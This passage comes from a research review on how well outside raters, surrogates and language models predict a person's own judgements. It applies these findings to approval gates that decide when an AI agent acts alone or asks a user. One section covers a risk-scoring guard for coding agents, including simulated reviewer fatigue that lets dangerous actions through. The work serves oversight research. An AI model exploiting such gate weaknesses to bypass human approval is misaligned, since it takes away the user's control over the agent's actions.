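Matching raters to authors helped only a little. It raised macro F1 by four points for pooled labels and by two points for individual raters (from 0.28 to 0.30). The benefit looks much larger in the median F1 per post, which was 0.29 for pooled labels from matched raters and 0 for those from unmatched raters. On at least half of the posts, then, the unmatched raters' majority label had nothing in common with the author's. But scores for single posts are coarse. More than a third of the posts with any emotion had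 only one, so a single tick could move the score from 0 to 1.

Two of the researchers then read the posts on which outsiders had done very well or very badly. Outsiders did well when the emotion was explicit. For example, a joyful post contained the word "happy", a grateful one said "thank you", and a confused one asked a direct question. They did badly on posts like the one about the dove because little in the wording pointed to a particular emotion. Many of their other failures were on Reddit comments, which they saw without the surrounding conversation. Finally, they did badly on posts that sounded emotional but that the author had marked "neutral".

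Those "neutral" posts are a reason to ask whether the author's label should be the standard. Authors labelled posts up to a year old, and the survey asked what each post expressed, which isn't always what its author felt. Two researchers also checked the authors' labels and judged that 9.2% had no reasonable basis in the post. Li and colleagues kept these labels, because nobody can verify what an author felt, and the check was itself an outsider's reading. Even if every flagged label were a mistake, there would be too few to explain scores as low as 0.3.

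### Conversations with chatbots

Labels collected soon after the event depend less on memory. For *AttuneBench* (2026), Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues had eleven US adults hold 200 text conversations with language models on topics such as money, politics and friends, and annotate each conversation in the same session. At every turn, participants answered yes-or-no questions about what the chatbot had done and what they would have preferred it to do. They also compared three replies: the original, a second that the model wrote after learning their preferences, and one they wrote themselves.

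The project was mainly meant to test models, but it included a small pilot with human outsiders. Three raters read seven of the conversations and predicted the participants' answers. They didn't know the participants' backgrounds or which reply the chatbot had given.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies the participant preferred | 50.0% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 54.2% |
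| Whether the participant wanted a given behaviour | 81.4% | 80.2% | 74.4% | 80.4% |

Rater 1 did no better than chance, which is 50% for these choices between replies. Rater 2 scored higher than the best model did on the full set of 200 conversations (64.6%). The raters barely agreed with each other about which reply the participant would prefer, with kappas between −0.02 and 0.23. A rater could also do quite well without understanding the participant. She wrote one of the three replies herself, so the rater could spot the human writing and assume that she preferred it.

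The scores of about 80% on the yes-or-no questions are raw percentages, so always answering "yes" would also score well if participants wanted most of the behaviours on the list. The raters' kappas with each other on these questions were 0.38 to 0.51, so they were at least picking up something in common.

One of the three raters turned out to have been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, this person matched 80.5% of their earlier yes-or-no answers and 60.0% of their earlier choices between replies. They repeated their rating of how clearly they had expressed their emotions, but changed their rating of how well the chatbot's responses had suited them.

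Both percentages fall inside the range that outsiders achieved. If the person's errors were independent and equally common on both occasions, 80.5% self-agreement implies an error rate of about 11% each time. An outsider who knew exactly what this person wanted would then match only about 89% of the recorded answers. For the choices between replies, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 72%, which is what the best rater scored. Data from one person and one conversation can't establish a general maximum, and measuring people's consistency would require much larger samples. But the example shows why a paired study should ask at least some participants twice, since researchers otherwise can't tell a rater who misunderstands people from one who has done as well as possible.

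### When averages agree and individuals don't

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024), an earlier and much larger comparison, used an existing set of 1,920 conversations with four chatbots designed to be empathetic. Participants had acted out an assigned emotion and situation, then rated the chatbot's politeness, empathy and other qualities, as well as the conversation overall. Svikhnushina and Pu paid other people to read the transcripts and rate the chatbots in the same way, with three outsiders for each task.

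For individual conversations, the correlation between outsiders' and participants' scores was 0.32, so the outsiders' scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the participants' scores. When Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the scores for each system, the correlation was 0.97. Errors about individual conversations largely cancel out when hundreds are averaged, as the theory of pooling predicts.

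The figure of 0.97 is based on only a handful of averages, and the correlation between rankings was 0.61, which was not statistically significant. The outsiders also missed that participants' ratings differed between happy and unhappy scenarios. Still, outsiders may be good enough for a developer who needs to know which of two chatbots people like better on the whole. An approval gate requires correct judgements about one person and one request, and the same raters did poorly at those.

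The transcripts contained at least some information about the participants' experience that the human readers failed to use. GPT-4 read the same transcripts, with detailed instructions, and its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the participants' ratings. The human readers also hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.05 and 0.11), and Svikhnushina and Pu had to reject a quarter of the completed assignments. Much of the error was probably noise, or different ideas of what makes a good chatbot. A low match between outsiders' ratings and the user's own doesn't by itself show how large the perspective gap is.

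Conversely, outsiders can agree closely with a model while both differ from the user. Tanaka and Inaba (2024), in *User Review Writing via Interview with Dialogue Systems*, built a system using an older version of GPT-4. It interviews a customer about a product, writes a review on their behalf and predicts their star rating. When outside readers rated the products from these reviews, their ratings differed from the system's predictions by an average of only 0.12 stars. The customers' own ratings differed by 0.57 stars, even though the customers had already seen the predictions, which may well have pulled their ratings closer.

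Tanaka and Inaba take this to suggest that the system's ratings are objective. Objectivity may be useful to shoppers, but it doesn't help a system meant to represent the customer. The outsiders and the rating model both judged the same text, so anything missing from it would mislead them in the same way. A developer who checked the predictions only against outside readers would have concluded they were almost perfect.

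The interview didn't solve the problem of missing information either. Outside readers of ordinary Amazon reviews differed from the reviewers' own ratings by 0.59 stars, about the same as the gap between the system and its users. A person can also recognise every statement in a summary and still find that it doesn't give her view. Most customers agreed that the generated review reflected what they had said, yet 27% thought they would need to rewrite more than half of it before posting it.

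### Searchers grade the raters at Microsoft

Search companies have long paid people to judge whether a page is relevant to somebody else's query. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft's Bing used searchers' own labels to grade these workers and to choose a language model that could replace much of their work. Bing was using this approach by late 2022, so the model is an early version of GPT-4.

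Thomas and colleagues start from the problem that raters can misunderstand what a searcher wants. Someone who types the name of her bank, for example, usually wants the bank's own website. If raters don't realise this, they will give the right result too little credit, however many of them there are. Microsoft's usual remedy was to study what searchers wanted, write guidelines and train raters to follow them. Thomas and colleagues instead collected searchers' own judgements and tested every source of labels against them.

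The searchers were mostly employees and contractors doing their normal work, though some feedback came from the public. They described what they needed and marked at least two results per query as good, neutral or bad. This produced about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other. A rater or model was right about a pair if it gave the preferred result the higher score.

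| Source of labels | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

Thomas and colleagues don't give absolute accuracies, so these figures are hard to convert into error rates. If typical workers ordered 60% of pairs correctly, a 28% improvement would bring the model to about 77%, and it would still get nearly one pair in four wrong. If they ordered 70% correctly, the model would reach about 90%.

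The comparison may also overstate how well the employees judged, since many of the searchers were their colleagues. Microsoft staff could also review the searchers' tags before adding them to the collection, so the standard was not purely the searchers' own judgement. The model's labels nevertheless appear to have been useful to Bing. Retraining parts of the ranking system on them produced, in a single step, an improvement that would normally have taken about six months.

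Thomas and colleagues also ran an experiment on TREC-Robust, a public dataset from a 2004 search competition in which trained assessors wrote the queries and then judged the documents themselves. On 3,000 pairs of queries and documents, GPT-4's kappa with the assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 versions of the prompt. Across 42 rewordings of the best-performing design, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and it was not obvious from the wording which versions would do well. For comparison, they cite an earlier experiment in which crowd workers judging documents from the same collection reached 0.24 to 0.52.

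Because small changes in wording can cause such large swings, first-party labels are valuable for choosing a prompt. To check that a good result wasn't luck, Thomas and colleagues repeatedly split the data in half, picked the best prompt on one half and tested it on the other. The chosen prompt beat the basic version in all 1,000 trials. A developer of an approval gate could similarly use a modest set of users' own decisions to choose which raters, instructions and models to use for labelling everything else.

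The mix of items in that set would matter a great deal. In the TREC sample, two-thirds of the documents were relevant, and with one of the best prompts the assessors agreed with 94% of the model's "relevant" labels. In the full collection, only 5.6% of the judged documents were relevant. If the model made errors at the same rates there, only about 31% of its "relevant" labels would be correct, because there are so many irrelevant documents that the mislabelled ones would outnumber the relevant ones it found. Similarly, a proxy's "approve" could be highly reliable on a balanced test but unreliable in use if users would refuse most of the requests. If they would welcome nearly all of them, "approve" would be more reliable in use than in the test.

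Since the switch, Microsoft has had trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's work every week, and specialists investigate any shift in how often the assessors disagree with the model. Large shifts are rare, and the specialists side with the model about as often as with the assessors. Thomas and colleagues warn that the method could deteriorate if website owners start writing for the model, or if a ranking system trained on its labels learns its quirks. They have also had to build harder sets of searchers' labels over time, because better models all score nearly perfectly on the old ones.

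### Patients and their relatives

Medicine has an older version of the paired design, in which patients say which treatments they would want in imagined emergencies and relatives or other surrogates independently predict their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a systematic review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, mostly about life-saving treatment. In a later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, median agreement across studies was 71% (range 33% to 100%). Agreement can be high even when surrogates miss most refusals. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 pairs, surrogates correctly predicted 96% of patients' answers about a clot-dissolving drug for stroke, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly everyone wanted the drug. Surrogates identified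 only one of the five patients who didn't want it.

### What helps an outsider

Visible cues make the clearest difference to how well outsiders' judgements match the person's own. In Li and colleagues' data, agreement with the writers was highest for anger, love and sadness, which people tend to put into words, and lowest for realisation, relief and approval, which depend more on the situation. Lubrano and colleagues found a similar pattern within single conversations. All eleven models were more accurate, by 3.0 to 7.6 percentage points, at judging what the chatbot had done, which is visible in the transcript, than at judging what the participant would have preferred.

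Shared background has helped much less. When Li and colleagues told the language models each author's age, gender and race, the median F1 stayed at 0.40, although the change in scores was statistically significant. The AttuneBench pilot found no robust benefit from similarity between rater and participant. In an early analysis of two raters, sharing the participant's gender seemed to help a great deal, but the effect shrank by about half and lost significance when a third rater joined. In a test on 25 conversations, giving the models a participant's psychological profile and mood beforehand didn't consistently improve their predictions either. Broad traits reveal little about how one person felt about one message, though they may matter more when a statement is about a group the raters belong to.

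Even people who know each other well have trouble predicting each other's preferences. A 2025 article on couples' end-of-life preferences, *I Wish I Knew*, cites evidence that surrogates' accuracy varies little with demographics and that earlier conversations about a patient's wishes may not improve it. But one study of 50 pairs in the dementia review linked such conversations to a 29% increase in accuracy. Surrogates' errors may be partly due to their own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that surrogates want to respect their partner's wishes but can't entirely put their own aside, and that some errors may come from different attitudes to risk. If so, asking an outside rater to predict the user's answer won't fully separate the perspective gap from disagreement.

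Knowing a person's goals should help more than knowing their age, but few studies test this directly. The outsiders in the AttuneBench pilot were very bad at inferring the goals participants had reported for the conversation, such as getting advice, venting or feeling less alone. Each rater's overlap with the participants averaged between 7% and 19%, measured as the number of goals both chose divided by the number either chose. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the raters may have ticked too few options, so they may have understood the participants somewhat better than these scores indicate.

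Thomas and colleagues found that giving the model a one-sentence description of what the searcher wanted raised its kappa by 0.01 on average, and adding a fuller account of which documents would count raised it by 0.06. Asking the model to score a page's topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall verdict raised kappa by 0.21. Stating the aim probably helped little because queries on these subjects, such as the Hubble telescope's achievements, already make most of it clear. Bing's own labels came with searchers' descriptions of their needs, and Thomas and colleagues expect the model to be less accurate on ordinary queries without them. They also note that their searches required no personal or private information. The taxpayer's case does require it, because nothing in the agent's request shows that a thief used her number last year.

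None of these studies asked anyone to approve an agent's action. They also mostly report how well outsiders did across all items, whereas a gate acts only on the items with the highest scores. The relevant figure for a gate is how often the user agrees when outsiders confidently predict a yes. The stroke study gives a rough estimate. Of the 195 surrogates who predicted that the patient would want the clot-dissolving drug, 191 (97.9%) were right. That would meet a cut-off of 0.9 but not the 0.99 suited to actions where a mistake would be very harmful. But those surrogates knew the patients, and almost every patient wanted the drug. Strangers predicting whether the taxpayer would share her social security number would have neither advantage, since Wu and colleagues' participants were split almost evenly over sharing theirs.

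## How stable raters' answers are, and what that does to measured cut-offs

Measuring noise requires the same person to judge the same output more than once, which rarely happens in most preference datasets. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two datasets for near-repeats. In PRISM, 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and scored the responses they received from 1 to 100, so the scores are first-party labels. In PluriHarms, 100 outside raters scored from 0 to 100 how harmful requests to an AI system were.

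Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

These percentages probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved identical responses. In the other 71, the person may just have liked one response more. The same chatbot wrote both responses in 44 of the 65 identical pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed only the inconsistent cases, so these 44 show that users' own labels can be unstable, but not how often they are.

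In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of scores came from only seven pairs of requests. In four of those seven, the researchers expected one request to look worse than the other. For example, one pair asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online and how to do the same with teenagers. About two-thirds of the inconsistent scores came from these four pairs.

In each of the other three pairs, the two versions were much the same request in different words, which makes these pairs a fairer test. On a question about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 5% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. On a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% did, and on a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did. One person scored one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. The wording also shifted the panel's average score for that request,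 which was 80 for one version and 65 for the other.

Gaps this large were over four times as common on the two technical requests as on the harmless one. If error rates on approval requests vary as much, a developer can't use the average rate to correct every cut-off.

### Whether unstable answers are preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that many recorded answers aren't preferences. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. They call such answers *non-attitudes* and put 25 of the 44 PRISM cases in this category. One user, for example, scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They class another 14 cases as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One user gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West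 is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The evidence for these categories is weaker than the evidence for instability. The researchers classified each case by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. They classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes, but that follows almost directly from the rule. The scores for "Hello" may also have varied for a reason, since PRISM users scored competing responses to the same prompt, and a plain greeting may look better beside a bad response than beside a friendly one.

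An unstable answer can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one option three times in four has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. An approval gate could also use such a preference. If the taxpayer would let the agent send her number 75% of the time, p is 0.75, which is below a cut-off of 0.9, so the agent should ask. A user with no view at all is a harder case, because her answer to the prompt would be as arbitrary as the rating.

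### What the filter removes

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moves average ratings by over 13 points.

The filter doesn't use repeated questions. Three language models sorted the requests into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme, the researchers then calculated an *inconsistency ratio*:

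inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores

They take a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable views and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. But requests within a theme are not all equally harmful, and a thoughtful rater may score them differently, so the ratio is a flawed measure of stability.

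Suppose raters A and B each score half of all requests at 80 and half at 0, and each would repeat their own answers exactly next week. On 20 requests about privacy, A scores every one at 80 because she thinks all such requests are harmful. B scores ten at 80 and ten at 0 because he distinguishes prying into a pupil's records from looking up where a chief executive studied. A's ratio is 0 and B's is about 1, so the filter keeps A and drops B, though neither has made a mistake.

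The filter seems to sort people by their views, since raters with high ratios gave much lower harm scores on average (a correlation of −0.65). The 13-point gap is between the more consistent half of the panel and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half raises the average by only about 6.6 points.

Removing permissive raters would flip some majorities even if those raters had all answered carefully. If 60% of the stricter half of a panel and 35% of the more permissive half call a request harmful, the full panel would vote "not harmful" by 52.5% to 47.5%, but the stricter half alone would vote "harmful" by 60% to 40%.

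Ghafouri and colleagues also don't make clear how they calculated the 18.6%. They simulated panels of five raters and compared the results with those from the full pool. Using only the more consistent half of the raters, as they recommend, flipped 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11, but they don't say how many requests there were. If the 18.6% refers only to the 17, there were about 91. If it includes both sets, there were about 150, and the recommended filter flipped only about 11% of them. They don't compare either result with dropping a random half of the raters, which would show how many flips come from having fewer raters.

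Carelessness may still explain part of the pattern, and the existing data could help test this. Careless errors pull scores towards the middle, so careless raters would score harmful requests too low and harmless ones too high. Permissive raters would give lower scores to both. If the less consistent half scores harmless requests no higher than the other half does, the filter is mostly removing raters who hold a more permissive view.

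The filter does not seem to pick out a demographic group, since age, gender, race, politics and education explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. The theme explained over four times as much of the variation as the individual rater did. That is a reason not to discard all of a rater's answers, because someone who looks erratic about economic harm may be steady about self-harm.

Real repeats would be better. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5–8% of each rater's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. But repeats can't identify a rater who consistently misunderstands the question, such as one who always reads "helpful" as "kind", because that rater's answers will still match.

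### How many raters make a reliable score

Even perfectly steady raters can disagree with one another, so researchers also measure the *reliability* of a score. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items, as opposed to differences between raters or random error. A reliability of 1 means that a new set of raters would give the items the same scores, and 0 means that the scores reveal nothing about the items. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

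k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, applied this kind of analysis to 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They kept the ratings of 117 paid raters, who were told to score each conversation on 18 qualities from the perspective of the person seeking a film. Reliability was highest for accuracy and satisfaction and lowest for how human the recommender seemed.

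For *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people rate pairs of chatbot responses from 100 PRISM conversations. Half of them read the responses and the others heard a computer voice speak them. The last column of the table gives the number of raters that would be needed for a reliability of 0.9, calculated with the formula.

| What people rated | One rater | Pooled score | Raters needed for 0.9 |
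|---|---|---|---|
| Film conversations: accuracy or satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 (about 5 raters) | 21 |
| Film conversations: humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 (about 5 raters) | 66 |
| Chatbot responses, read | 0.24 | 0.74 (about 9 raters) | 29 |
| Chatbot responses, heard | 0.31 | 0.81 (about 9 raters) | 20 |

In both studies, a single rating provides little information about the item. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeler, which limits how informative such training data is, although choosing between two outputs may be easier than scoring them.

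Müller and colleagues also report a stricter calculation, in which the reliability of a single rater was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. They attribute this to some raters being harsher than others, but that is doubtful because both calculations count differences in harshness as error and so should give similar results. A problem in fitting the statistical model seems more likely, and a separate agreement measure supports the higher figures.

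The raters also had trouble telling the qualities apart. Their scores for satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system rose and fell together, as did their scores for accuracy, ease of use and transparency. Müller and colleagues call this a *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences every answer. The "trust" scores may therefore be reliable partly because they reflect a general sense that the conversation went well. Raters at an approval gate might similarly judge whether the tax tool looks respectable when asked whether the taxpayer would mind sharing her number.

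### Reliable about what?

All these figures describe agreement among outsiders. Nobody checked the film raters' scores against the scores of the people who had wanted a film. The correlation between a pooled score and the user's answers can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a reliability of 0.74 limits it to 0.86. But high reliability doesn't guarantee any minimum correlation because, as with kappa, outsiders can agree perfectly and still be wrong about the user.

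The limit helps to explain why outsiders' ratings of single conversations had a correlation of only 0.32 with participants' own in Svikhnushina and Pu's study. Agreement among the outsiders was at most 0.11. If that figure approximates the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.27, and its correlation with anything can't exceed about 0.52. Much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation was therefore due to noise or disagreement among the outsiders, whose effect more raters could have reduced.

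Broukhim and colleagues could measure the perspective gap because the original PRISM users had scored the same responses. On average, people who read the responses gave scores within half a point of the users' own, while people who heard them scored 7.3 points higher. The half-point difference is an average, so differences in opposite directions could cancel out. Outsiders who scored half of the responses 30 points too high and the other half 30 points too low would have matched the users' average exactly.

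Broukhim and colleagues' comparison between formats shows that a reliable score can depend on whether raters read or hear an item. For each pair of responses, they counted the one with the higher average score as the winner. Readers and listeners chose the same winner in 53 of 100 pairs, barely more than the 50 expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is noise, since many pairs were nearly tied and agreement rose when only clear winners counted. But the format also seems to have changed people's judgements, in different directions for different prompts. The winner changed in 68% of the pairs that made sense only with the previous turn, compared with 35% of the others.

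The format also changed the meaning of a given score. When raters declared one response better, their scores for the two differed by a median of 34 points among readers and 20 among listeners. If a developer used the readers' data to set a 30-point cut-off for a clear preference, applying it to the listeners would count most of their preferences as ties. An agent that asks for approval by voice may similarly need its own cut-off.

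### Scoring a classifier against stable opinions

Noise and disagreement among raters also distort the accuracy figures used to judge a classifier. Developers usually compare the classifier's labels with the majority label, which hides everyone who disagreed. In 2021, Gordon and colleagues proposed an alternative called *disagreement deconvolution*. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) describes it as comparing the classifier's label with each rater's stable opinion, the label that person would usually give.

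Suppose 70% of raters call a comment toxic, and a retest suggests that each recorded answer has a 10% chance of being the wrong way round. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Remove the noise. The formula for random flips gives a stable share of (0.7 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2), or 75%.
2. Compare the verdict with each stable opinion. A classifier that answers "toxic" is right for 75% of people and wrong for 25%.
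3. Do the same for every comment and combine the results into whichever measure the developer normally uses.

This classifier would have scored 100% on the comment against the majority label and 70% against the raw answers, where the raters' slips count as its errors. The adjusted score of 75% is the highest possible for any rule that gives everyone the same verdict.

Gordon and colleagues tested the method on three tasks involving social judgements and two standard machine-learning tasks. According to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, performance fell more on subjective tasks such as toxicity than on objective ones. Papenmeier and colleagues report the opposite, but the survey's account is more consistent with how the method works, because rescoring lowers a good classifier's score only where people consistently disagree with one another.

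A later project, *Venire* (2024), gives an idea of the size of the effect without the correction for noise. Venire is a system that helps online moderators decide which cases need a second opinion. Its model predicted the majority's verdict on toxicity with 87% accuracy and individual raters' labels with 82% accuracy, although it had information about who the raters were.

The adjusted score depends heavily on the estimate of noise. If the developer in the example assumed that 25% of answers were flipped, the stable share would rise from 75% to 90%, and the classifier would look much better on the same data. Loose definitions of inconsistency, like the one that counts different responses as repeats, would therefore count real dissent as noise. The method also can't identify a perspective gap, because it counts a mistaken assumption as a stable opinion if raters hold it consistently.

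For an approval gate, the main lesson is that confidence in a majority label isn't the probability that a user approves. In the earlier example of 101 raters and 60% approval, a classifier could rightly be 98% confident about the label even though 40% of users would refuse. With a cut-off of 0.9, the agent would act if the gate used that confidence, but would ask first if the gate used the estimated share of approvals.

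Papenmeier and colleagues' own experiment suggests that people notice which items a classifier gets wrong. They showed 225 participants invented classifiers that sorted sentences about shopping for a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers were right 73% of the time but made different kinds of mistakes. Participants judged a classifier less accurate if it failed on easy sentences than if it failed on ambiguous ones. Errors also count differently under deconvolution, because a wrong verdict on a unanimous item is wrong for everyone, while siding with the minority on a 60–40 split is right for 40%.

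### A guard for coding agents

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies a cut-off in a setup close to a real approval gate. The agent writes software, and its actions include installing packages, deleting files and deploying code. A guard scores each action's risk from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. The agent acts if the score is below the cut-off and otherwise asks a person.

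Turan labelled 125 actions as safe, needing approval or deserving a block, and chose a cost for each outcome:

| Turan's label | Number of actions | Cost if the agent acts | Cost if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

Letting the agent take all 125 actions would incur a total penalty of 52 × 5 + 31 × 50, or 1,810. Asking about all of them would incur 42 + 31, or 73. The guard could reduce the penalty further only by finding actions that are very likely to be safe. Acting has a lower expected penalty than asking only when the probability of safety exceeds 83% if the alternative to "safe" is "needs approval", or 98% if it is "should be blocked". These thresholds follow the same logic as the rule 1 − A/L, except that here asking carries no penalty when an action needed approval.

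The guard did not reach those levels on this set, and its best policy was to ask about almost everything. To avoid missing any dangerous action, it had to raise a false alarm on nearly every safe one. It still ranked risk better than chance. Turan measures the average error rate among permitted actions as the guard permits more of them. The guard's result was 0.374, while with these labels a random order would give about 0.66 and a perfect order about 0.30. Even a guard that ranks most actions well can be unable to act alone, because a few dangerous actions with low scores are enough to rule out a useful cut-off.

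The result depends on the mixture of actions as well as the costs. Turan chose hard cases, and two-thirds of the set is dangerous. Suppose instead that an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 950 are safe, 40 need approval and 10 should be blocked. Under the same cost table, acting on all of them would cost 700 and asking about all of them would cost 960. Few developers would accept ten disasters to save 260 interruptions, which suggests that 50 may be too low a cost for a disaster, or that no single number can represent it.

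The labels are as uncertain as the costs. Turan had three reviewers label the same actions, and their agreement was moderate (overall kappa 0.52). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. If the agent acted whenever its reviewer would call an action safe, switching from the cautious reviewer to the pragmatic one would raise coverage from 36% to 70% with no change to the guard. By Turan's own labels, at least 45 of the 87 actions the pragmatic reviewer called safe needed approval or should have been blocked.

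These reviewers were language-model personas rather than people, and they were instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, so some of the disagreement comes from the design. Differences in risk tolerance are real disagreement and call for different cut-offs, so Turan's term "noise floor" does not fit them. The reference labels have a similar weakness because they are one person's judgements. The personas' majority answer matched those labels 74% of the time, and there is no evidence of which was right in the remaining cases.

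The cost table also assumes that a person who receives a request always makes the right decision. Turan drops this assumption in a simulation where the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. In the simulation, asking about every action lets through 57% of dangerous actions, while asking about 64% of actions lets through 42%. Asking more can therefore be less safe if people tire in this way, but Turan chose the rate of decline rather than measuring it.

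### Models that predict the spread of answers

If a gate depends on the share of people who would approve, a developer can train a model to predict that share directly. *Jury Learning* (2022) cites models that output the distribution of raters' labels instead of a single verdict. In *Venire*, a model predicted with 70% accuracy whether raters would disagree about a comment, or 73% when given the raters' identities.

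*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to language models that judge chatbot responses. Each model takes two responses and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the second. One version was trained on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, and the other on 50,000 prompts with one label each.

A model can learn how opinions are spread from single labels if its reward favors accurate probabilities. If it predicts a probability p that a person prefers the second response, it receives 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the person did prefer it and 0 if not. Suppose 70% of people prefer the second response on a set of similar items. A model that always predicts 100% on these items earns 0.70 on average, one that predicts 50% earns 0.75, and one that predicts 70% earns 0.79. Over many such items, the model does best by predicting the true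 share.

With the same total number of labels, the version trained on single labels did better. More varied prompts seem to have helped more than cleaner labels for each prompt. This is useful for training, but a developer can't check the predicted share on an item with only one label.

Such training is meant to make a model *calibrated*, meaning that among the cases where it predicts 90% approval, people approve 90% of the time. The table compares the best trained version with the original model's confidence and with *temperature scaling*, a simple correction that makes all of a model's confidences more or less extreme by a common factor. The error column shows the typical distance between the predicted and measured shares, calculated from the reported mean squared error.

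| Base model | Method | Typical error in predicted share | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Original confidence | 34 points | 12.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | Temperature scaling | 29 points | 8.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | Trained on single labels | 28 points | 8.8 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original confidence | 42 points | 21.0 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Temperature scaling | 34 points | 15.3 points |
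| Qwen-2.5-7B | Trained on single labels | 30 points | 10.2 points |

Training improved calibration for both models, but on Gemma the simple correction, temperature scaling, did slightly better. Training also made the verdicts more stable and raised Gemma's agreement with the majority label from 81% to 87%. Temperature scaling can't raise agreement because it never changes which response the model favours. When asked to state its confidence directly, the original Qwen model gave the same verdict only half the time after the two responses swapped places, compared with 90% after training.

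The remaining errors are large for an approval gate. Some of the 28 points come from measuring each share with only ten labels, but about 23 remain even after the largest possible correction for that. The average calibration gap of 8.8 points could also matter a great deal near a strict cut-off. If the model predicts 90% when the true share is 81%, and an unwanted action is ten times as bad as a prompt, acting does 1.9 times as much harm on average as asking. The gap at the top of the scale may be smaller or larger than the average, so a gate's developer would need to measure it there.

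Calibration alone doesn't make a gate useful. If 60% of all requests get approval, a model that predicts 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but never reaches the cut-off. The model also has to separate the requests that nearly everyone approves from the rest.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, played the personas that served as "people" in both this training data and the data behind the calibration figures. But Li and colleagues also tested their models on about 1,000 comparisons that three human experts had each judged. The trained Gemma model matched the experts' majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This is evidence that the training carries over to human judgements, but majority labels can't be used to check whether a predicted 90% corresponds to nine people in ten.

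## When the majority overrules the people concerned

Whenever raters disagree, a majority vote overrules someone. If the minority changes from item to item, the pooled labels represent each rater about equally well. If the same people are outvoted repeatedly, a developer who trains on those labels builds a system that ignores their judgments. Researchers need each rater's answers to find out which is happening, but developers often publish only the pooled label.

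### Whom a majority label represents

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, examined three datasets that keep each rater's answers, on hate speech, sentiment and emotions. They measured each rater's agreement with the majority label using kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. For joy, most raters agreed with the majority to a similar extent. For disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3, as did more than 450 of the 1,481 raters for sentiment. Each rater's own vote counted toward the majority label, so their agreement with everyone else's votes was probably even lower.

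Kappa can be low partly because one answer is rare, as in the stroke study. A companion study, *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021), reports that raters applied each of six emotions to between 1.6% and 4.0% of the texts in the same emotion dataset. A rater with a low kappa may also have a different idea of disgust or may have been careless, and Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that noise explains some of the low scores.

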